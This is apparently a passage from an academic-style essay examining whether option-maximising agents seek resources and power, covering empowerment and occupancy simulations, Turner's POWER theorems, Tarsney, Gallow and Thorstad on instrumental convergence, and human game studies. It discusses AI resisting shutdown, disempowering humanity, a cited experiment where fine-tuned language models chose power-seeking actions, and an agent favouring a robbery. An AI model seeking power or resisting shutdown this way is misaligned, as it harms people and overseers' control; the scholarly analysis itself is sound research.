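In the four-room world, the five-step empowerment agent of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues moved endlessly back and forth between the food and the middle of its room. The agent can reach many cells from the middle, and the food is only two diagonal moves away, so it is always within the horizon. When energy runs low, the agent leaves a cell with nine immediate moves for a corner with four. It would have no reason to make this very short detour if the food restored no energy, so food passes the value and detour tests for this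 agent too, but the agent never needs to look for a second source.

### Did the designers build the result in?

A sceptic can reply that these agents eat because their designers decided that an agent with no energy has only one action forever. Its future then has no variety, so an agent that maximises variety is bound to look for food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote accept part of this, writing that the pressure to survive emerges "implicitly through the treatment of terminal states".

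The objection is right about survival. If a living agent always has nine moves, the variety of its choice at each step is

$$H(A \mid s) = \ln 9 - D,$$

where $D$ is zero if the agent chooses evenly and grows as its choices become more predictable. The agent therefore earns $\ln 9$ for every step it is alive, and pays a cost for being predictable. In such a world, maximising occupancy amounts to maximising survival with an added taste for variety.

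Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give a partial answer. Their agent that tries only to minimise $D$, which means choosing evenly, died very quickly in the same grid with the same death state. So the death state alone doesn't make an agent look for food; the agent must also gain something from being alive.

How the designer describes death matters just as much. Suppose a dead agent could still choose among nine moves, none of which had any effect. An occupancy agent with $\beta = 0$ would count those moves as variety, for the same reason that it would enter the sealed room with twenty useless buttons, so it would have no reason to eat. An empowerment agent would still avoid death, because useless moves give it no control. The objection is therefore much stronger against maximum occupancy than against empowerment.

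Active inference is sensitive to a similar choice, the penalty for death. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set this penalty to zero, the active-inference agent rated being nearly dead above having full energy for every $d$ up to about 2.5. They used a penalty of 100 in their main comparison, although the agent's stated preferences implied about 1,382. The higher penalty made the agent live longer but explore less, so the lower one does not explain why it made fewer trips than the occupancy agent.

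An instrumental subgoal is supposed to follow from a final goal and the facts of the environment. The designers assumed that an agent without energy has no choices, which is a reasonable way to model starvation, but they did not program the mouse to lead the cat around the obstacle. The food experiments show that option-maximisers can find direct and indirect means of staying alive. They provide much less evidence about whether such agents would acquire things they don't need to survive.

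### Boxes, blocks and a bridge

Klyubin and colleagues report that in simple grid worlds, empowerment draws an agent to places where it can manipulate an object, such as a box it can push, even though it can survive without one.

A small calculation on the endless grid shows why. With a horizon of two steps and nothing nearby, the agent can reach 13 cells. If it stands next to a box it can push, it can reach 16 combinations of its own position and the box's. If it can't sense where the box is, the total falls back to 13. If the box is stuck, it blocks the agent's way and the total is only 11. So the agent has a reason to approach a box only if it can move the box and perceive the result.

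The box passes the value test, and the agent doesn't seek it out if it is stuck, as the second half of the detour test requires. But the agent sacrifices no options by walking across an open grid to reach it.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, gave agents something closer to a resource. Their world is made of blocks, as in Minecraft, and an agent can carry one block at a time, then put it down or destroy it. To judge a situation, the agent tries 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions in a model of the world and counts how many different locations it ends up in. It then takes the action that leads to the highest count. Holding a block doesn't itself raise the count, so a block is useful only if it helps the agent reach more locations.

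In one experiment, a stream of lava divided the world, and the agent started on the smaller side. Touching lava killed the agent, after which its movement commands did nothing. Salge and colleagues set no penalty for dying. Nearly all the agents immediately picked up a block a step away from the lava, placed it over the stream as a bridge, and crossed to the larger side.

This result is a better answer to the sceptic than any of the food experiments. The lava was contained and the agent was safe where it stood, so it didn't need to cross to avoid death. It crossed because there were more places to go on the other side.

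Does the block pass the detour test? Salge and colleagues compared three kinds of agent that used the same rule but had different bodies, each in a small world of its own with a floor of earth:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug up blocks and used them to build staircases.
- An agent that could fly dug out the blocks and destroyed them, because they were only in its way.
- An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was.

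Blocks don't help the flying agent reach more locations, and it gets rid of them, which supports the second half of the test. The first half is more doubtful. Salge and colleagues think that each step towards the bridge raised the bridge-building agent's count, so the simulation doesn't show that the agent would accept a loss. The block also fails the representation test. Salge and colleagues point out that an observer might think the agent had the goal of making the other side accessible, although it only compares the results of its possible next actions.

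The agent that couldn't climb stayed on the surface. Its count included all the places it could reach by digging down, but it couldn't get back up once it dug. So it kept the option of digging without using it, like the student who never enrols. The problem of endless waiting therefore occurs in a simulation as well as in the arithmetic.

In a third experiment, lava spread slowly across the surface from one corner. Some agents ended up on an island they had built, some dug tunnels, and others stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. All runs began from the same conditions and differed only because action sequences were sampled randomly. Safety passes the value test here, but an observer who saw only a run with a dam might have concluded that the agent specifically planned to build one. Salge and colleagues describe representative runs but do not report how often each outcome occurred, so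 it is hard to tell how reliably the agents protected themselves.

### Discs, tools and ropes

In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulated tool puzzle, the causal entropic force acts only on the large disc, but the path entropy includes the movements of every disc. The disc stuck in the tube adds little to the variety of future paths, but it can add a lot once it is loose.

The other puzzle is about cooperation. Two discs sit in separate compartments, each with a handle, and a string connecting the handles runs around a bar that holds a third disc out of reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that pulling both handles together moved the bar much more strongly than pulling one. They also started the two discs at different distances from their handles, so they had to coordinate their timing. Each disc followed its own causal entropic force. The discs lined up, pushed down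 on the handles together, and brought the third disc within reach.

If the force works as described, the small disc and the handles pass the value test. The detour test needs a run with a fixed target disc, which the letter's results do not include. The rope puzzle fails the representation test for the same reason as the tool puzzle.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, raises a more basic problem and argues that the stated rules should produce no force at all in the reported examples. If a system's next state depends only on its present state and chance, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. In these simulations, the entropy of a step depends only on the strength of the random kicks, which is the same everywhere. Suppose each step adds 1.42 nats. Ten steps then add 14.2 nats whether the particle starts in the middle of the box or in a corner, so there is no entropy gradient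 to push it towards the middle.

According to Kappen, walls don't change this, because an elastic bounce only turns a path into its mirror image. A force did act on the particle in the earlier example of a five-cell corridor, but that particle had two possible hops in the middle and only one at each end, so the amount of randomness varied with its position.

Kappen considers possible answers to this objection. If the walls absorbed the particle, there could be a force, but the behaviour would then come entirely from the walls, and Wissner-Gross and Freer state that collisions are elastic. If time is continuous, the path entropy is infinite unless it is measured relative to some reference motion, which Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify. Finally, if the calculation leaves out some of the positions or speeds, the entropies of the steps no longer add up in this simple way. Kappen accepts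 that this might explain the tool and rope puzzles, but not the particle in a box or the cart that balances a pole.

Something in the software moved the discs in the simulations, but Kappen's argument casts doubt on whether it was causal path entropy as the paper defines it. Until someone resolves this, the puzzles are weak evidence about what option-maximisers do. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, also calls the central claim "only partially true", but the comment mainly offers alternative formulas for the force and has less bearing on the simulations.

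Earlier work gives the pole-balancing result better support. Klyubin and colleagues had already simulated a cart that could push left or right and greedily maximised its empowerment over ten steps. It kept the pole balanced without being given that task. Their method doesn't use causal path entropy, so Kappen's argument doesn't affect it. Their result is more modest, though, because the cart only kept a pole from falling, whereas Wissner-Gross and Freer report that theirs swung up a hanging pole.

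Claims that option-maximising software traded stocks, or broke the simulation it was running in, are anecdotes unless someone describes the set-up and compares the result with another agent's. A trading program could make money in a rising market just by holding shares.

### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet shown an option-maximiser pursuing a long, costly credential in a complex world. In the grid experiments, food is a short walk away and takes effect as soon as the agent reaches it. The bridge takes a few actions, each of which seems to improve the agent's position. None of these agents has to spend a long period with fewer options to have more later, as a student does, and none has money to save or spend on different things.

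The calculations in the previous section predict that some agents would get the degree and others would not, but those agents know in advance exactly where the degree leads. An agent that has to search for the benefits could easily miss them. Suppose the degree requires four particular actions in a row, and the agent samples 1,000 random sequences with twelve possible actions at each step, as the block-building agents do. The chance that any of its sequences starts with those four actions is about 5%. An agent that learns by trial and error has a similar problem, because it has to complete the degree by accident at least once before it can learn what the degree is good for. The four-legged robot trained for about three million steps in a world with a single food source.

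One possible remedy is to let the agent choose among skills, so that "finish the course" is a single choice instead of a long series of steps. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest extending maximum occupancy to actions that last for many steps, but they have not tried it. A designer who supplies that skill has already done part of the agent's work, so a convincing experiment would have the agent learn its own skills in a world with many courses, most of them useless. The experimenter could then remove the benefits of the course the agent had chosen and see whether the agent dropped out.

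## Why agents with other goals also seek options

The simulated agents looked for food because food gave them more options. An agent with an ordinary goal might look for the same food because it can't reach its goal if it starves. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares such agents to drivers who have different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. Bostrom made a similar claim about intelligent agents in general, without a formal proof. Researchers have since tried to prove versions of it, and their results help show when agents with ordinary goals would behave like agents that maximise options.

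### POWER

Turner and colleagues, in the 2021 version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function $R$, which gives every state a number. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the largest discounted total of rewards that an agent could collect starting from state $s$. The POWER of $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big],$$

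where the average runs over reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. POWER is roughly the reward per step that someone could expect if they had to choose a starting point now and would learn their goal only afterwards.

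The main example in the paper is a small world that Thorstad later adapted into Dreamland. An agent at a fork can enter the left-hand room, enter the right-hand room, or shut down, and it can never return to the fork. Each room has an upper and a lower state. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state or switch between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay only in the lower state, because it has to leave the upper one after one step.

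Turner and colleagues describe an agent's options by the patterns of visits that its policies could produce. After shutdown there is one pattern. From the lower state on the left there are two, because the agent can stay or alternate. From the lower state on the right it can also move up and stay there, which makes three. Suppose the reward for each state is independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. One state is then worth 1/2 on average, and the better of two states is worth 2/3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these are the values of each state, alongside its value to a maximum occupancy agent with $\alpha = 1$:

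| State | Patterns of visits | POWER | Value to a maximum occupancy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lower left | 2 | 0.59 | 4.95 |
| Lower right | 3 | 0.67 | 6.93 |

Both measures rank the states in the same order, but they differ greatly on shutdown. Shutdown is worth nothing to the occupancy agent, but it has three quarters of the POWER of the right-hand room, because an agent with a randomly drawn goal might prefer being shut down. With these rewards, the best choice at the fork for a very patient agent is to go right in about 47% of cases, go left in 29%, and shut down in 24%.

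The measures also differ in the value they assign to moving between states. An agent with a reward function never does better by alternating between the two right-hand states than by staying in the better one, so Turner and colleagues can ignore alternation in their proofs. A maximum occupancy agent values the room because it can keep switching.

### What the theorems prove

These figures depend on the choice of distribution. If shutdown were the only state with a reward, it would have the highest POWER. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues consider every way of reshuffling the same rewards among the states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many reshufflings support it as contradict it.

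"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that a state with more options has at least as much POWER as a state with fewer, for most reward functions. One state has more options than another if the patterns of visits available from it include a copy of those available from the other, after some states are renamed. The paper also proves that moving towards more options is optimal for most reward functions, provided the agent has no other way into either of the regions it is choosing between.

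The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right. If we exchange the rewards of each left-hand state and its counterpart on the right, going right becomes strictly better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so the reshufflings that favour the left cannot outnumber those that favour the right. For some reward functions, more reshufflings favour the right. For example, if the upper state in each room has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the swap changes nothing, and going right is better because only there can the agent stay in the upper state.

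A further theorem covers many more environments, but only for agents that care solely about their average reward in the very long run. These agents tend to end up in whichever part of the world offers more places or cycles to settle into. In Pac-Man, for example, they tend to avoid dying immediately, even though most of the reward functions don't resemble the game's score.

The degree example doesn't meet the condition about separate regions, because an agent that takes an ordinary job can still enrol later. The long-run theorem does apply. If the rewards for the 68 jobs are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, the probability that the best job requires the degree is 64/68, or about 94%. When it does, an agent that is patient enough will get the degree.

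However, the move that leads to more POWER is not always optimal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go north, which keeps three final destinations open, or north-east, which keeps only two of them open. With uniform rewards, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern state 2/3, so an agent that maximised POWER would always go north. Yet going north is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for an agent whose favourite destination is one of the two that can also be reached by going north-east.

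Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the results to a class of agents that don't behave optimally, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). Krakovna and Kramár (2023) extended them to agents that learn their own goals and represent them internally.

### A degree for someone with a career in mind

Suppose each job pays a fixed reward per step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and studying pays nothing. The best of $k$ jobs pays $k/(k+1)$ per step on average, which is 0.80 for 4 jobs and 0.985 for 64. By increasing the number of jobs from 4 to 64, the degree raises this expected reward by only 23% but triples the logarithm of the number of jobs.

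An agent that has to choose between enrolling now and never enrolling, before it knows which jobs it will like, should enrol if

$$\gamma^4 \times 0.985 > 0.80,$$

which means $\gamma$ above about 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the maximum occupancy agent. So there is a wide range of discount factors at which having options as a goal justifies the degree and having them as a precaution does not.

An agent that already knows its tastes makes a different comparison. It enrols only if its favourite graduate job, discounted by four steps of study, is better than its favourite ordinary job. With uniform rewards, the probability of this is

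$$\frac{64}{68}\,\gamma^{16}.$$

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Occupancy agent prefers enrolling now to never | Agent that will learn its tastes later enrols | Share of agents that enrol if they know their tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | No | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | Yes | No | 3% |
| 0.9 | Yes | No | 17% |
| 0.96 | Yes | Yes | 49% |
| 0.99 | Yes | Yes | 80% |

Even at $\gamma = 0.99$, a fifth of the agents with a specific goal gain nothing from the degree. Those that do enrol want the degree for one job, and would value it just as much if the other 63 jobs were removed. Removing those 63 jobs would therefore be a good way to distinguish these agents from an option-maximiser.

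The difference grows as options become more plentiful. Suppose a second degree takes another four steps and raises the number of jobs from 64 to 4,096. The logarithm of the number of jobs doubles, so the occupancy agent prefers the second degree to stopping at the first if $\gamma$ is above about 0.84. An agent that doesn't yet know its tastes would probably find a good job among the first 64, so the expected reward of the best job rises only from 0.985 to 0.9998, and this agent prefers the second degree only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.996.

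This levelling off is partly due to the uniform distribution. If most jobs are mediocre and a few are superb, rewards might instead follow an exponential distribution (cut off at some very high value, because POWER requires bounded rewards). The best of 64 jobs is then worth 2.3 times as much as the best of 4, and the agent should get the first degree if $\gamma$ is above about 0.81. In the extreme case where only one of the 68 jobs is worth anything, the threshold falls to 0.5. An agent that adds up the discounted number of jobs has the same threshold, which fits Kreps's result that counting options amounts to preparing for tastes that each favour a single option. Depending on which goals it might turn out to have, an agent that seeks options as a means can therefore be more or less eager for the degree than one that seeks them as its goal.

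### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

In another appendix, Turner and colleagues return to their objection that empowerment's horizon is arbitrary, and show that letting the horizon grow without limit may not help. Suppose an agent starts in a hall that leads to two rooms, and each room leads only back to the hall. The agent can be in either room after an odd number of steps, but only in the hall after an even number, so its empowerment alternates between 1 bit and 0 bits as the horizon grows and never converges. POWER, by contrast, converges as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

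An example illustrates their complaint that empowerment misses control along the way. In two imaginary towns, a student chooses between two summer jobs and then has one of two permanent careers. In the first town, the summer job determines the career. In the second, the student can combine either job with either career. Empowerment is always 1 bit in both towns, because the student has two possible positions at every horizon. But a student who likes one summer job and the career tied to the other can have both only in the second town. With uniformly distributed rewards and $\gamma = 0.5$, POWER is about 0.62 in the first town and 0.67 in the second.

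This is a good reason to doubt empowerment as a measure of usefulness, but it isn't an objection to option-maximisers in general. An agent that counts whole paths also prefers the second town, where it has four paths instead of two.

In reversible settings, POWER has much the same limitation as empowerment with a long horizon. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. POWER therefore gives a very patient agent almost no reason to prefer one state to the other.

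POWER also counts things that an agent doesn't know how to do. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a player has the power to win. They suggest averaging over the best policies that the agent knows. In their example, an agent starts out acting at random, then learns how to reach three final states and eventually five. Under this definition, with uniform rewards, learning raises the agent's POWER from 0.50 to 0.75 and then to 0.83, although its surroundings haven't changed.

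### Ranking situations without knowing the goal

The POWER theorems assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney instead considers agents that maximise the expected utility of a final outcome, in any finite sequence of choices. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each possible outcome. The agent's utilities can be drawn at random from any distribution that doesn't favour one outcome over another in advance, doesn't rule out any utilities, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything.

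Tarsney defines four ways in which one situation can give an agent more power than another, and proves how each affects a choice between the two:

| What the more powerful situation offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | Is more likely to choose it than not |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
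| A copy of the other's lotteries with some outcomes renamed, and more | Is at least as likely to choose it as not |
| A renamed copy, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Is more likely to choose it than not |

Staying alive usually gives an agent more power in the first sense, assuming a living agent could produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information never reduces an agent's power in this sense, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. An all-purpose resource such as money or energy might let it shift probabilities in any direction, although Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. An agent would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to gain power of this kind.

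When the more powerful situation contains only a renamed copy of the other's options, its extra options may not make a random agent more likely to choose it. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers A to B goes up, and one that prefers B to A goes down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either. An agent that always chose the larger number of lotteries would go down.

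Many pairs of situations don't fit any of these relations, and Tarsney proves that no other definition of power can fill all the gaps. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent chooses between two offers:

- It can rule out one outcome and receive one of the other nine at random.
- It can triple the chance of one outcome relative to each of the others. That outcome then has a probability of 1/4, and each of the others has a probability of 1/12.

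Easy-to-please agents, who each like nine outcomes and dislike one, prefer to rule out the bad outcome. This guarantees them a good one, while the other offer gives them only an 11/12 chance. Hard-to-please agents, who each like only one outcome, prefer the other offer because it gives them a 1/4 chance of getting that outcome, while ruling something out gives them only a 1/9 chance. Neither population favours any particular outcome in advance, and distributions that meet all of Tarsney's conditions can come as close to either as we like. A complete ranking would put one offer above the other or treat them as equal, so it would make the wrong prediction for at least one population.

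This result also applies to option-maximisers, because a count that gives every situation a number is a complete ranking. Whichever count a designer chooses, the option-maximiser will make some choices differently from most agents in some population with ordinary goals. Options are useful for many goals, but no single count can measure how useful they are for all of them.

The exception is an agent that could come close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could be in a better situation than this, so the gaps in the ranking hardly matter. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. But an agent living among many others of similar strength has no such prospect, and it may have to give up things it wants, such as a quiet private life, to seek power. Tarsney's results predict much less about what such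 an agent will do.

### What is useful may not be worth pursuing

Critics of the theorems question whether agents would pursue power at all and how far they would go. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth the effort of getting it. A billion pounds would help most people with most of their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

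Gallow finds that a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires would be somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three acts, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29% instead of a third each. In many decisions the agent would also be more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. It would also be biased towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. If it values the prizes independently, its favourite is one of the later nine in nine cases out of ten, so it usually waits.

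Gallow denies that this last bias amounts to seeking power or even survival, although it seems to support keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either stop safely or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with playing than with stopping, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

Whether an option-maximiser would play depends on what follows the safe option. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a maximum occupancy agent would play about 72% of the time if the safe option left it no further choices, but only about 4% of the time if the safe option returned it permanently to the four ordinary jobs. Gallow's example shows that a bias towards later choices *can* lead an agent to choose danger, but in most real situations, staying alive leaves an agent with many choices.

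Gallow also proves that a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. This is compatible with instrumental convergence, because the result compares complete plans and instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. In the game with ten prizes, each plan is equally likely to be best, so the best plan will usually begin by waiting, as nine of the ten do. Similarly, if resources make many more outcomes achievable, most of the best plans might begin by acquiring them.

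Gallow's view also has some support here, because the results of improving one's intelligence or technology are hard to predict, and a random agent is less likely to choose acts that leave more to chance. Which effect is larger depends on the details of the agent's situation. The assumption that the agent values each future independently also matters a great deal. If the ten prizes are nearly identical, for example, an agent with ordinary tastes has little reason to wait.

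Tarsney addresses Gallow's complaint that some accounts make power useful by definition. He accepts that his own first results are mathematically elementary, but thinks they still matter because they concern what agents would choose and what risks they would take, as well as what they would find useful. His view seems right when an agent can gain power without giving anything up, but Gallow's point about the billionaire still holds when the agent has to give up something else.

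### How far an agent would go

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help many agents achieve their goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** many agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** many agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

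Thorstad finds money useful and hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that AI threatens humanity must show that AI would pursue useful things to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad thinks existing arguments support only weaker claims.

He makes a similar complaint about the theorem on shutdown. Resisting shutdown would make an AI harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but that doesn't explain why it would try. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER would disempower anyone else.

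Thorstad also objects to drawing conclusions from reshuffled rewards. An agent that values shutdown at 3, both left-hand states at 2 and both right-hand states at 1 will shut down. Most reshufflings of those numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The reshufflings matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this to a person who helps an old lady across the street. The person could have committed many crimes against her instead, but that doesn't mean it was only luck that they didn't want to.

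This is a strong objection to reading the theorems as forecasts. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than pick one at random. But training doesn't always steer agents away from power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 experiment in which the language models fine-tuned to maximise reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. A forecast depends on which goals training actually produces, and neither a count of reshufflings nor an analogy with a well-brought-up person can settle that.

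Tarsney's exception for near-absolute power is the best available reply on catastrophic pursuit. An agent with a good chance of controlling nearly everything would have a reason to try, unless it already expected a very good outcome or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. The reply still assumes that the agent places too little value on what people would lose, and Thorstad wants an argument for that assumption.

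One agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and each would give way if another suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the order. They would have to compete for that power only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way. Agents that disagree about larger matters are likely to have to compete for power at least some of the time.

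### When options are the goal

Much of this dispute is about whether most goals make options useful. The answer doesn't matter for an option-maximiser because its designer has specified its goal, so nobody has to draw goals at random or decide how easily it could have had different ones. Tarsney's hard-to-please and easy-to-please agents differ on which options matter, but a fixed count determines which ones matter to an option-maximiser.

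Gallow's distinction still applies, because something that would increase the number of options may not be worth pursuing. One example is the degree that the greedy empowerment agent keeps putting off.

Thorstad's question about how far an agent would go still applies, but his reason for not robbing the bank does not, because a pure option-maximiser has no other values to weigh against its options. Suppose it has 4 choices at every step, a successful robbery would permanently raise this to 64, and prison would leave it with one. If it maximises the logarithm of the number of choices, it prefers the robbery as long as the chance of prison is below 67%. An agent that didn't yet know its tastes and maximised expected reward, with the same uniform rewards as before, would accept a risk of up to 38%. The option-maximiser accepts more risk in this example because it values the extra choices more.

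An option-maximiser would not necessarily try to take power from everyone. Money is useful only because other people sell things, so an agent that ruined the economy would have little to spend it on. Gallow notes that other people also tend to force more decisions on an agent, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. But people can also lock doors, compete for the same fuel and switch the agent off. Anyone arguing that an option-maximiser would disempower people has to show that people close off more futures than they open, by the agent's own count.

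## How subgoals can become lasting goals

An option-maximiser that recalculates its count at every step cannot keep a subgoal that has stopped helping. When the lift breaks, for example, the lobby robot stops fetching the keycard. A subgoal can last after it stops helping only if something stores it separately from the calculation that produced it. Genes could store it over many generations, and habits or the weights of a neural network could store it within one agent's life. The agent might then keep collecting keycards for their own sake, which would give it a final goal that nobody chose.

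### Drives that evolution may have built in

Klyubin and colleagues note that a species can try only a tiny fraction of all possible behaviours, and that a single wrong action can kill. They suggest that a general drive to have more options could guide an organism where evolution has not yet supplied a more specific drive. The organism can work out what options it has from its immediate surroundings, so it gets feedback long before it reproduces. If one thing repeatedly turns out to matter, the general drive may "crystallize" into a specialised drive for that thing.

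The main advantage of a crystallised drive is that it saves computation. Suppose we breed lobby robots and keep the ones that reach the most floors. A robot that likes keycards for their own sake can get to the lift without working out what a card opens, so after enough generations most of the robots might like keycards. If the lifts then stop working, the robots will go on collecting cards. At that point the cards fail the value test, and the robots fail the second half of the detour test.

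This is still a hypothesis. Klyubin and colleagues simulated a robot dog that forms concepts of its context and the evolution of a sensor, but not a general tendency to seek options turning into a specific drive. Natural selection will spread a drive that adds options only if it also helps organisms reproduce.

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) extends the idea to people. Reproduction comes so long after birth (about $10^{11}$ "neural clock cycles", by his estimate) that a brain could not plan for it explicitly, and empowerment is a nearer target. He argues that the drives for power, knowledge, status, curiosity and fun are all "instrumental subgoals or manifestations of empowerment". Status brings options because much of what a person can do depends on other people. Curiosity comes first because an agent has to learn what its actions do before it can use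 them to control what happens. Cannell's main exceptions are sexual attraction and the love and empathy that bind people to family and allies.

The part about curiosity is the easiest to support. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) notes that an agent needs a model of how its world works to compute its empowerment, and that seeking information improves this model. But curiosity can conflict with empowerment. Cannell points out that curiosity is often defined as maximising surprise, while an agent with good control of its surroundings is rarely surprised.

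The phrase "subgoals or manifestations" is ambiguous. It could mean that each person works out or learns that status and fun lead to options, and pursues them for that reason. Or it could mean that evolution built in these drives because they tended to give our ancestors more options. The obvious objection to the first reading is that children and animals play and explore long before they have any basis for knowing that it will give them more control later. Cannell leans towards the second reading, though he thinks people may learn the value of money more directly. Coins are too recent for evolution to have produced a specific drive for them.

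The difference matters because on the second reading people want fun as an end in itself, and have no reason to give it up for more options. To tell which reading fits a given drive, we could use the detour test. Someone who wants status only for what it makes possible should stop caring about it on learning that they will spend the rest of their life alone. If they still care, the drive may be innate or a long-standing habit, so we also need to know how it developed. An experimenter could raise young animals in enclosures where exploring never leads to anything new they can do. The animals should explore much less than usual if they learn to explore because it gives them new options, but they should still explore if the drive is innate.

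Comparing children with adults is less informative. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* raises the possibility that children explore differently because they have had different experiences and make different assumptions. An innate drive can also appear late, as sexual attraction does.

### What people pursue when nobody sets a goal

The best evidence that people seek options comes from Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to make new ones. Fire and earth make lava, for example. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, and players can discover up to 720 elements. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 online players, who received no payment or score.

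They measure an element's empowerment by counting the different elements it can help to make. "Human" scores 83 and "alien" scores 1. This counts results one combination ahead, so it is closer to mobility than to Klyubin and colleagues' channel-capacity measure.

Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it had a high score, a pattern almost absent in simulated random play. They were also more likely to keep playing after making high-scoring elements. To compare explanations, Brändle and colleagues paired each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have tried, then estimated how well different strategies predicted the choice. Empowerment had a coefficient of 0.38, and a preference for rarely used elements had a coefficient of 0.22.

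A failed combination produces nothing, however, so players who only wanted their next attempt to work would also seem to seek empowerment. Brändle and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, pairing successes with successes and failures with failures. The coefficient fell to 0.08, and to 0.06 when they controlled for players' tendency to reuse recent elements. The original analysis calculated empowerment from neural networks' predictions and the second from the game's actual rules, so the drop isn't an exact measure of how much of the original effect came from players seeking success. A further analysis that controlled for the predicted chance of success gave a coefficient of about 0.12. Players do seem to care about what an element leads to, but the effect is much smaller than the original coefficient suggests.

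Two smaller experiments tested whether players need to understand the elements. In one, 97 people played a simplified version of the game with ordinary names and pictures. In the other, 98 people played by the same rules with nonsense names and scrambled pictures. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in the first and −0.05 in the second. So people pursue options when they can foresee them, as the argument for acquiring credentials requires.

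The scrambled elements led to just as many new ones as before, so this isn't the detour test. A detour test would involve telling players that "human" no longer combines with anything and seeing whether they still try to make it. People in the experiments were also paid for making new elements, so productive elements were a good way to earn money. The online players weren't paid, but many of them may have wanted to complete the collection, so options could have been a means to something else for them too.

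In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Lidayan, Du and colleagues used Crafter, a richer game that resembles Minecraft. Players gather wood, build tools, mine stone, and have to eat, drink and sleep. The analysis covered 24 adults and 26 children, who played for up to 20 minutes without being told of any goal. Lidayan and colleagues also trained 13 copies of each type of agent for a million steps each. One type was rewarded for reaching novel situations, another for visiting varied ones, and another for staying alive and unlocking achievements such as making a pickaxe.

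Adults reached higher empowerment than the children or any of the agents, and people with higher empowerment tended to unlock more achievements. But this correlation is weak evidence that they were seeking empowerment, because progress in the game tends to raise measured empowerment whatever the player's motive. Lidayan and colleagues estimated how much control a player had in each situation from what that player had tried there, then added up the results over all situations. A player who makes a pickaxe gets into new situations and learns what works in them, which tends to raise the total.

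The agent rewarded for achievements ended up with more empowerment than the children, although none of the agents was rewarded for empowerment. The study therefore can't show how an agent that maximises future options would play.

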